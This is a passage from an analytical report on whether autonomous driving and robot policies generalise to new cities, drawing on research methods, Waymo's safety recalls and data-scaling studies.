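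| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

Comparing a model's score in its home city with its scores elsewhere can be misleading. The model trained in Pittsburgh did better in Las Vegas and Boston than at home, either because Pittsburgh's scenes are harder or because the model had too little training data. It is safer to compare different models in the same test city, by reading down a column. Local data helped in Boston, where the model trained there scored 73.3 and the three trained elsewhere scored between 45.5 and 67.0, but in Singapore the local model scored lowest.

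Self-supervised encoders had mixed effects on NAVSIM. In Latent TransFuser, the version without lidar, a frozen MAE encoder pretrained on square nuScenes images raised the average score in unseen cities by about 3 to 5 points, depending on the training city. Adding the same encoder to the lidar version changed the score little for models trained in Las Vegas or Pittsburgh, but lowered it by 3 points for those trained in Boston and by 15 for those trained in Singapore.

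Naeinian and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the side of the road on which cars drive, which is the left in Singapore and the right in the three American cities. Boston-trained models lost more performance in Singapore than Singapore-trained models did in Boston. Both had to switch sides, so the switch alone cannot explain this difference. The NAVSIM scores are also inconclusive. The Singapore model did worst in all three American cities, which could be due to the side of the road or to its having the least training data. It also scored only 41.0 in Singapore, where it didn't have to switch sides, so low scores there need another explanation.

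Which direction is harder also varies between studies. In Yasarla and colleagues' tests, the small SparseDrive had a larger error going from Singapore to Boston (1.01 metres) than the other way. Wang and colleagues' unadapted policy also failed more often in that direction, in 63.3 per cent of scenes.

*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained a small vision-language model on first-person driving footage only from countries that drive on the right, then tested it on footage from countries that drive on the left. The model's understanding of scenes and distances remained fairly stable, but its motion planning got worse. A model trained on 200,000 samples from China showed a similar pattern in Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea, with the largest drop in choosing what the car should do next.

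### Practising on the new city's map

Wang and colleagues' method, NOMAD, takes a policy trained by imitation in one city and trains it further by self-play on the lane map of a new city, with a penalty for departing from what it first learned. The developer saves versions of the policy during training. Versions that complete more journeys drive slightly less like people, so the developer can choose one with the preferred balance of the two.

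The charge keeps the driving human. Without it, a policy can learn to reach its destination by lurching along in ways no person would. In simplified form, training maximises

**reward − 0.08 × D(π₀ ‖ π)**

where π₀ is the Boston policy, π is the new one and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that the Boston policy would keep right with a probability of 90 per cent and keep left with 10 per cent. If the new policy reverses these, D is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76, and the charge is 0.14. Reaching the destination earns 1 point, so the policy can afford to change sides if that is what gets it there. It has no reason to change a habit that works equally well in both cities.

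NOMAD improved in Singapore mostly by keeping the car on the road. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent. In the transfer from Singapore to Boston, the failure rate fell from 63.3 to 13.6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also tested variations of the method. A policy trained in Singapore without imitation first reached nearly all its destinations but drove much less like a person. Adding 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore brought only a modest further gain. This is perhaps the most useful result for a developer, because the map costs much less than the recordings. The practice took 72 hours on one data-centre processor, or the equivalent.

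The test was easier than driving on a real street. Each scene lasted nine seconds, and in the main results the same policy drove every moving car, so the other traffic behaved the way it did. The simulator supplied the positions of nearby cars and lanes directly and moved each car exactly as the policy specified. Wang and colleagues add that incomplete maps leave gaps in the practice, for example where cars park at the kerb, and that maps don't show local driving courtesies.

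### A codebook of driving behaviour

RoCA, from Yasarla and colleagues at Qualcomm, works with camera images. It adds a second predictor to an existing planner, and this predictor helps train the planner.

The planner first turns the images into tokens, which are lists of numbers that describe the situation of the car and of each vehicle around it. RoCA compares these tokens with a codebook of typical situations. To build the codebook, Yasarla and colleagues sorted paths that human drivers had followed into 112 groups of 64 similar paths, such as gentle left turns. Training then gives each path its own token, which represents the kind of situation in which a driver would take that path.

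In a new scene, RoCA picks the group that fits best and compares the car's token, e, with the group's 64 stored tokens, B. It combines their paths using a Gaussian process, a statistical method for predicting from similar examples:

**predicted path = group's average path + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ W**

**uncertainty = κ(e) − κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ κ(e, B)ᵀ + noise**

Here κ measures similarity, and W lists how each stored path differs from the group's average. The more a stored situation resembles the present one, the more its path influences the prediction.

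The second formula gives a higher uncertainty when the present situation is a poor match for the stored ones, a warning that the softmax formula described earlier cannot provide. If the group held only one stored situation, with similarity k to the present one on a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty would be 1 − k² plus the noise. Before the noise is added, a close match of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and a poor match of 0.2 gives 0.96.

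During training, RoCA pushes the planner towards the predicted paths, giving less weight to less certain predictions. The car can then drive with the improved planner alone, so driving takes no extra computing. In a new city, RoCA can keep training the planner on local images, with or without recordings of how people drove there.

The table shows the results for planners trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, in metres of error with the collision percentage in brackets.

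| Training | VAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 1.25 (0.43) | 0.90 (0.17) |
| Boston only, with RoCA | 1.18 (0.21) | 0.79 (0.15) |
| RoCA, then Singapore's images without human paths | 1.03 (0.19) | 0.71 (0.13) |
| Ordinary retraining on Singapore's human paths | 1.19 (0.26) | 0.54 (0.11) |
| RoCA, then Singapore's human paths | 0.95 (0.18) | 0.49 (0.10) |

In the first two rows, the only zero-shot ones, RoCA reduced the error by 5 per cent for VAD and 12 per cent for SparseDrive. Local data reduced the error more, and for SparseDrive, ordinary retraining on local human driving beat RoCA without local data. The collision rates are based on very few cases, because the entire nuScenes validation set has only about 6,000 samples, so a rate of 0.1 per cent is about six samples.

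The uncertainty estimate may be the more practical part. Yasarla and colleagues used it to choose the 15 per cent of Singapore's training data on which RoCA was most uncertain. Retraining with RoCA on that data cut SparseDrive's error to 0.56 metres, close to the 0.54 from ordinary retraining on all the data. A random 15 per cent gave 0.63. A developer entering a new city could therefore send cars to film first, then pay for careful processing of only the scenes with the highest uncertainty.

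A car can also adjust its model as it drives, without separate training. The method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* closed 10 to 36 per cent of SparseDrive's gap in the three districts of Singapore.

All of these cross-city results for camera-based planners are open-loop. In conference slides, Yasarla and colleagues (2026) also report a closed-loop test on Bench2Drive, in which RoCA raised another planner's driving score from 77.74 to 80.38, but that test did not involve a move between real cities. A real car has to interpret camera images of a new city while driving there, but NOMAD drove in closed loop without having to interpret camera images, and RoCA's cross-city tests did not require it to drive.

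### Wayve's tour

In 2025 Wayve ran a single driving model in 90 cities in 90 days, across Europe, North America and Asia. It did not retrain the model for any city and used no detailed maps. According to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), the cars drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, half of that time in dense urban areas. They drove through storms in Montana, hairpin bends in the Alps and narrow backstreets in Yokohama.

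Most of these cities were not unseen in the sense used here, because Wayve already had some data from them. The test fleet had never driven in 62 per cent of the cities, but Wayve had some data from carmakers or other companies for 47 per cent. It had no data for 14 per cent, or about 13 cities. The model had also trained on recordings from Wayve's own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, which included driving on both the left and the right.

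Wayve's announcement does not give a rate of crashes or of interventions, when the supervisor had to take over. What it published about the tour is compatible with one intervention an hour, or 10,000 in 10,000 hours, which would make the car tiring to supervise. It is also compatible with one every hundred hours, or 100 in total, which might make the car seem almost ready to drive alone. The tour shows that the model could operate on real roads in many places with a person ready to correct it, which none of the simulated tests can show. It does not show how much worse the model drove in the 13 new cities than in London. Wayve could answer that by publishing interventions per hour for each group of cities, along with how it chose the routes.

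Wayve (2026) later reported that its model had driven zero-shot in more than 500 cities within a year. According to Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*, "zero-shot" here means that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for each city. Some of the cities may still have supplied training data, as many of the first 90 did. The number of cities also does not measure how well the car drove in them.

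Wayve's other results suggest that local data still helps. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that when the company moved from British to American roads, it collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks, after which its model performed almost as well as it had in Britain. In a Wayve graph reproduced in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, models trained on both British and American data make smaller errors in several regions, including Germany, which was new to them. The graph shows how closely the models' outputs match recordings, much as an open-loop test does.

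Outside accounts are rarer. *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) describes a December morning that Dickmann, an independent engineering consultant, spent in one of Wayve's test cars with a company vice-president. Dickmann arrived sceptical and left cautiously optimistic, with the impression that Wayve had "already solved a surprising number of hard problems". But one ride is not enough to measure how often a rare failure occurs, and Leonberg is a short drive from Stuttgart, where Wayve's fleet collects training data.

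## Which failures on public roads come from unfamiliar scenes?

Driverless taxis carry passengers without the human supervisor who rode in Wayve's cars. In the United States, their makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, so the public can read about some failures in detail. The best-documented recent failures involve Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Some happened during uncommon events, such as a flood, in cities Waymo had served for years, and others in everyday scenes that the software recognised but handled wrongly. None clearly came from driving in a new city.

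### A test for attributing a failure

Three questions help to separate the possible causes:

1. Was the place new to the operator's cars? If that was the cause, failures should be more frequent there than in cities the company has long served, and should become less frequent as it collects local data.
2. Was the event rare? A rare event should cause trouble wherever it occurs, including in the cities the company has served longest.
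3. Did the car mishandle a familiar scene? There should then be evidence that the software recognised the scene, or that an earlier version coped with it.

A failure can have more than one of these causes. A car may drive into a flood both because its training data contained few floods and because its developers set the wrong rule for deep water. Waymo's defect reports do not list the streets in its training data, so how long Waymo has served a city is only a rough guide to how familiar the city is to its cars.

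The table gives the most likely answers for six groups of failures.

| Failure | New place? | Rare event? | Recognised but mishandled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Driving on into floodwater, April 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Stalling on flooded streets, November 2026 | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Entering freeway roadworks, April and May 2026 | Possibly | Possibly | In part |
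| Entering closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Unlikely | Possibly | Unclear |
| Misjudging a police officer's hand signals, 2026 | Unclear | Fairly | Possibly |

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it too soon.

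Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Manufacturers write these reports, so this is the company's own diagnosis. The cars already had a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

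This is the clearest case of a familiar scene mishandled, because the known violations began after a software release, which did not change the city or how common school buses were there. Waymo distributed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known violation, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then drove past the stop arm. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated the software between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a defect, and the remedy is usually a software update, so the cars can stay in service.

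Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate makes the fault look rarer than it was, because most miles contain no stopped bus. Violations per stopped bus would be more informative, but the filing does not give the number of buses the cars met. Testing the August release on a few hundred simulated school buses might have exposed the fault before any passenger experienced it.

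Officials of the Austin school district counted at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, as Coglianese reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

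These later violations are harder to attribute, because they could come from the original fault, in situations the update did not cover, or from a different fault. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, writes that schools recorded 19 violations in total in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo reports no school-bus citations since March 2026. Waymo came to both cities later than to Phoenix, where its public service began, so unfamiliar streets may have contributed. But counts from two school authorities cannot show whether the cars did better elsewhere.

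Some of Waymo's other recalls also involved everyday objects. In *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Parks mentions low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles. Every city has these objects, but a thin chain across a driveway is hard to sense.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA later reminded the company that it still had to describe a final remedy.

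The car's sensors had detected the water, so the failure was in the decision to continue. The rarity of floods may still explain that decision. Water five centimetres deep can look the same as water fifty centimetres deep, and a system with few examples of either has little basis for choosing when to stop. The filing does not include the city's name or the reason the car slowed instead of stopping.

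About two weeks after the recall became public, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). The problem seems tied to the weather in several cities, which fits a rare event better than a single unfamiliar place.

The next case happened in San Francisco, one of Waymo's main markets. Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in California since 2023, according to a California State Assembly document. During heavy rain on 18 November 2026, one Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo had tracked the storm and put fewer cars on the road beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The details of the storm disruption come from The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service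 on Nov. 18, 2026*, a register entry based on press reports.

San Francisco's streets were familiar to the cars, but that much water was rare. The reports do not show whether either car made a mistake. Since the April recall, Waymo's cars are supposed to stop at the edge of a flood, and a car that does this also blocks traffic. A breakdown in the water would be stronger evidence of a wrong decision, unless the water rose after the car had stopped. The interim remedy concerned faster roads, so it is also unclear whether it applied to these streets.

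### The first freeway failures

Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News's *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It added freeway rides for selected passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). Phoenix was therefore familiar by the spring of 2026, but the freeway service was only about five months old.

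On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how its cars identified closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

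Waymo gives two possible causes for these 13 incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Unfamiliar signs or layouts could explain a failure to recognise the construction zone, but the wrong weighting would be a fault even in a scene the software had recognised. Waymo does not say in the filing which cause applied to each of the seven Bay Area cars.

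In the same week, a passenger said that a Waymo car had driven through cones, swerved around lorries and sped away from the police. SFist reported a second video in which a remote operator, a person elsewhere who advises or directly controls the car, took over before this began. If this was one of the seven cars, human instructions may also have contributed, though the filing does not mention a remote operator's part in any of the incidents.

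Waymo said at the time that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, that would make 380,000 passes and about one failure in 29,000. This rate makes the cars look safer than they were, because the total probably includes many zones on ordinary streets, where the recalled fault did not apply.

The incidents were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 on two days. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas one human driver may still read it correctly after another has misread it. The 13 incidents may therefore represent only a few distinct scenes.

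### The fix and the return to freeways

Waymo installed new software from 16 to 29 June. The update improved how its cars recognise freeway roadworks and respond to emergency vehicles there, gave roadworks more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be inside a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and let remote operators help more if a car entered a construction zone. Freeway service began to return on 25 June.

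The incidents behind the next recall began 14 weeks later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

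On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It called their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Technopolis News reported in *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) that the DMV noted the cars had kept entering these zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed the May incidents.

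California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November, the company filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. It had no permanent remedy yet, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

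Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a recurring pattern. It is unclear from published accounts which is right, because they don't include how each car got into a closed lane. If the autumn closures looked much like those in May, the update failed in scenes Waymo already knew about. The update may instead have worked on those scenes but not generalised to closures with different signs or layouts. A later software release could also have brought the fault back, much as the August release created the school-bus fault in a system that had already driven 100 million miles.

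### Testing the fix in enough different scenes

Developers can check a fix by replaying the incidents that prompted it, here the 13 from April and May. To learn whether the fix generalises, they also need a held-out test on other closures. The test should include lanes closed with barrels or lorries as well as cones, closures with missing or fallen signs, and closures at night and in rain.

The incident on Interstate 280 shows how a fix can be too narrow. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the police were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on a freeway with no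 cones, signs or workers. A test that included police vehicles only beside roadworks would have missed this problem.

Hogan was confused by a traffic break after moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. A person can handle an unfamiliar situation by using general knowledge, such as what flashing lights mean. The Waymo car passed the police cars, even though the company had driven in the area for years. It is unclear whether its software failed to recognise them or recognised them and passed anyway.

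A test with too few closures can also miss a fault by chance. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 150 freeway closures a day during the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The 11 incidents would then amount to about one failure in 545 passes. If failures were independent, a test on 200 randomly chosen closures would have had a 69 per cent chance of finding no failures, and a test on 600 would still have had a 33 per cent chance.

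The incidents are clustered, which makes this harder. If one car fails at a road closure, the next is likely to fail there too. The developer therefore learns little more from driving past one closure 200 times than from driving past it a few times, and would learn more from driving past many different closures.

Waymo's filing does not describe how the company tested the June update, so the public cannot tell whether it used too few scenes, chose scenes that were too similar, or passed a good test and was unlucky. Freeway service returned nine days after installation began, which is enough time to test many simulated closures but few real ones of each kind.

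Before freeways reopen to Waymo's driverless system, the DMV wants fixes for the known incidents and proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### Police directing traffic

The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November, also covering 4,488 vehicles, concerned police and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

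Few trips involve an officer directing traffic, but every large city has events and power cuts that require one, so developers can anticipate it. The car had apparently understood the first signal. It may have failed because it stopped following the instruction once it could no longer see the officer. The household robot that lost sight of a spill behind its own arm had a similar problem. If so, more examples of hand signals would help less than examples in which a lorry passes in front of the officer and the right action is to keep waiting. It is not clear from the published accounts whether this was the cause, or where the collision happened.

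### Crash rates and other operators

Listing one company's failures can make it look worse than its competitors. The California State Assembly document describes Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state, so Waymo has had more opportunities to fail there. Cruise, a former competitor, lost its permits for driverless testing and deployment. BGR mentions a federal investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology based on 58 incident reports, but that total does not show whether the cars were in new places, met rare events or mishandled familiar scenes.

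Waymo says that its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers. The company's figures, as Potter reports them, are 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury, over the miles its cars drove without a person at the wheel. A reduction of this kind is

**reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)**

An 82 per cent reduction would mean that Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers had 100. If the comparison is fair, passengers are much safer in these cars than you would expect from the recalls alone.

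Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and at two million miles a week it would have passed 200 million by the summer of 2026. That is enough to compare rates of common kinds of injury crash, but still little for comparing deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an equally safe fleet would average two in 200 million miles and have a 14 per cent chance of having none.

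Waymo compares its cars with what it calls statistically comparable human benchmarks. The result depends on how well those benchmarks match the roads, times and weather in which its cars drive. Some human crashes happen in floods and storms, when Waymo may suspend its service. If the benchmark includes them, Waymo's reduction in crashes will look too large. Unreported crashes can have the opposite effect, because people often do not report minor ones, which makes human driving look safer than it is. An independent calculation from the same crash records would be more convincing, since Waymo has an interest in the result.

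Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described above. The 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November involved no collisions. Human drivers break these rules too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. Nobody files a national defect report when a person drives into a closed lane, so we cannot tell from the number of recalls whether Waymo's cars do this more often than people.

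In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened inquiries, and the crash is still under investigation. A child near a school is an ordinary scene. The car may have mishandled it, or the child may have appeared too late for any driver to stop.

A driverless car can also have a low average crash rate but a high risk of crashing in unfamiliar scenes. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through freeway roadworks, and human drivers are equally likely to crash on every mile. If a driverless car is 20 times as likely as a person to crash in roadworks but 90 per cent less likely to crash elsewhere, its overall risk is 0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 20 = 0.102 of a person's. The published reduction would be 89.8 per cent instead of 90. This would barely change a passenger's overall risk, but the people repairing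 the freeway would face most of the added danger.

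## Does training in more places close the gap?

Machines trained in more places fail less often in new ones, but each extra place helps less than the one before. In the largest test on physical robots, failures fell by about 15 per cent each time the number of training locations doubled. At that rate, halving the failures takes about 19 times as many locations.

"More data" can mean more hours of recording, more places or more objects, and the three usually grow together. A developer who records in 200 homes instead of 100 also gets twice the hours and many new mugs, kettles and taps. If the robot then does better, the developer can't tell whether the extra hours, places or objects helped. To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the other two constant.

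### Counting levels in a video game

An early experiment used CoinRun, the game in which agents in a later study ran past a coin that researchers had moved. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 generated levels, or an unlimited number, and tested them on new ones. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so only the number of different levels changed. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with two neural network designs.

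| Training levels | Simple network: training levels | Simple network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For both networks, the generalisation gap fell from about 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to under 2 points with 16,000. On new levels, the deeper network was no better than the other after training on 100 levels but far better after training on 2,000, so its design helped only when the training was varied enough.

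Some tasks need more varied training than others. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved only 87.5 per cent of new ones, and the gap closed when they trained on about 128,000.

One generator made all the CoinRun levels, so even an unlimited number of them would still share coincidences such as the coin always being at the far end. Recording more homes likewise cannot remove a coincidence that all the recorded homes share.

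### Bottles and computer mice in 32 places

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, made the first careful measurement of this kind with a physical robot arm. They used hand-held grippers to record two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat.

For each task, the researchers ran three experiments: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. In each experiment they trained 21 policies, varying the number of places or objects from 1 to 32 and how many of the roughly 120 demonstrations from each they used. They tested every policy only on places or objects absent from its training data. The testers shuffled the policies and scored each attempt without knowing which policy controlled the arm.

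The robot adapted to new objects more easily than to new places. After training with only eight bottles or eight computer mice, it scored more than 0.8 out of 1 with unfamiliar ones. Adding training places raised its score more slowly than adding objects did.

When training drew on a set of about 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places, performance levelled off after around 800 demonstrations. Once there were 16 places, recording four objects in each instead of one also made almost no difference. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and recording about 50 demonstrations with one object in each.

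They tried this method on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon recording demonstrations in 32 places. In eight new places, the robot then succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts with towels and 90 per cent with chargers. That is impressive for so little data collection, but each policy did only one short task, and people wheeled the arm up to the table. Zheng and colleagues' refrigerator trials showed that a robot that has to park itself can fail just because it parks badly.

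The results roughly followed a power law:

**E = β × N^(−α)**

Here E is how far the score falls short of perfect, N is the number of training places, β is the shortfall after training in one place, and α sets how quickly the shortfall shrinks. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues scored about 0.93 with 32 places, and they predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, each with its own mouse. If the curve passes close to the 0.93 score, each doubling of the number of places removes about 30 per cent of the remaining shortfall.

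The prediction extends a curve through six points to 37 times the number of places recorded, and assumes that the shortfall can shrink to zero. In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the mouse task with 64 pairs of places and objects and found the same trend, but 64 is far fewer than the 1,191 in the prediction.

### Sidewalk robots in four countries

Errors have more time to compound when a robot drives along a sidewalk for minutes than when it puts a mouse on a mat, which takes seconds. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, studied small sidewalk robots that players around the world steer over the internet as a game. After discarding faulty data, they had 4,565 hours of recordings from 161 locations in 35 countries.

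Their policy receives one camera image and the distance and direction to a goal, with no map or memory. They tested it in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana on routes of 250 to 400 metres, divided into 30 short segments. When a robot failed a segment, a person drove it to the start of the next. Over all the experiments, the robots drove 125 kilometres by themselves.

The first experiment compared three kinds of training data. All 153 locations in the first row were more than 95 kilometres from every test route.

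| Training data | Interventions per 100 metres | Average distance before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 hours from 153 other locations (zero-shot) | 0.86 | 64 m |
| The same, plus 25 hours from each test location | 0.67 | 123 m |
| 25 hours from the test location only | 1.86 | 39 m |

The sidewalk robot's zero-shot policy completed nearly as many segments as the policy that also had local data. This resembles π0.5's result after training in 104 other places. But with local data, the robot went almost twice as far before its first failure.

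The two measures differ because a robot gets a fresh start after each failed segment. A robot delivering a parcel alone has to get through every segment in turn, so the distance is closer to what its owner would care about. But the distance is less certain, because it averages only 12 runs for each kind of training data, and one hard junction near the start of a route can change it a lot. In three of the four locations, the local data included the test route.

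Training on local data alone worked poorly. In Wuhan, China, the robot often followed a route from its training instead of heading for its goal. In Botswana, it only drove straight ahead and failed every segment.

Suomela and colleagues then trained 21 policies, varying the number of locations, up to 64, and the hours recorded in each. Recording for more than about two hours per location made almost no difference. Adding locations helped even when the total recording time stayed at 128 hours.

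Policies trained in eight locations fell below the overall trend of improvement because they made the robot spin in endless circles in Kenya. Training in more locations fixed this. Suomela and colleagues suspect that recording quality varies between locations.

### How many more places would it take?

The fitted curve has the same form as Lin and colleagues', with E now standing for the share of segments that the robot fails. If each doubling of N removes 15 per cent of failures, then

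**2^(−α) = 0.85, so α ≈ 0.23**

**doublings needed to halve failures = log 0.5 ÷ log 0.85 ≈ 4.27**

**increase in locations = 2^4.27 ≈ 19 times**

Halving the failures would take about 2,900 training locations, up from 153. If interventions fell at the same rate, the robot would need help every 230 metres instead of every 116. At that rate, it would take about 1.5 million locations for the robot to need help only once a kilometre.

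The next table shows how strongly the answer depends on the gain from each doubling. The first row uses the sidewalk robots' rate, the second the rate implied by the mouse prediction, and the third a hypothetical rate.

| Failures removed by each doubling | Places needed for half the failures | For a tenth | For a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 times as many | 18,000 times | 6 trillion times |
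| 30% | 4 times | 88 times | 680,000 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Nobody has checked the sidewalk curve beyond 64 locations or on more than four test routes, and it could well flatten, so the larger numbers are not forecasts. The zero-shot robot's most common failure was leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn or failing to turn round when its next goal was behind it. Suomela and colleagues think this may be due to noisy compass readings in the training data and a lack of longer-term planning. Collecting data on more streets with the same compasses would not fix either problem.

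### Could a car become reliable enough this way?

A car has to fail far less often than a sidewalk robot. Waymo issued a recall over a school-bus fault that had led to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Suppose a driving model needs help once every 1,000 miles and its developer wants to reduce that to once every million. Failures would have to fall to a thousandth of their current rate, which is the last column of the table. At the sidewalk robots' rate of improvement, that would take training in far more places than exist on Earth.

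Self-driving researchers have mostly measured the effect of training on more hours of driving, not in more places. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained camera-based models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than 10 countries. They kept the training and test areas separate, so memorising streets could not improve the models' results.

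In the open-loop test, they measured how far the planned path ended from the human driver's after three seconds. They estimate that reducing this error by 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, while reducing it by 5 per cent would take 273,000. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they fitted a curve with a floor:

**error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)**

The formula sets the error to about 1 after 16 hours of training and gives 0.581 after 8,192 hours. By this formula, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only another 6 or 7 per cent.

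However, that floor is specific to one network. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. As in CoinRun, developers need a better network to get the full benefit of more data.

The results were more discouraging in the closed-loop test, where Naumann and colleagues ran the models in a realistic simulator on two motorway routes with little traffic. The main task was to stay in lane. The distance the car drove before leaving the road grew with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Varying the training images and enlarging the part of the network that plans the path did not help.

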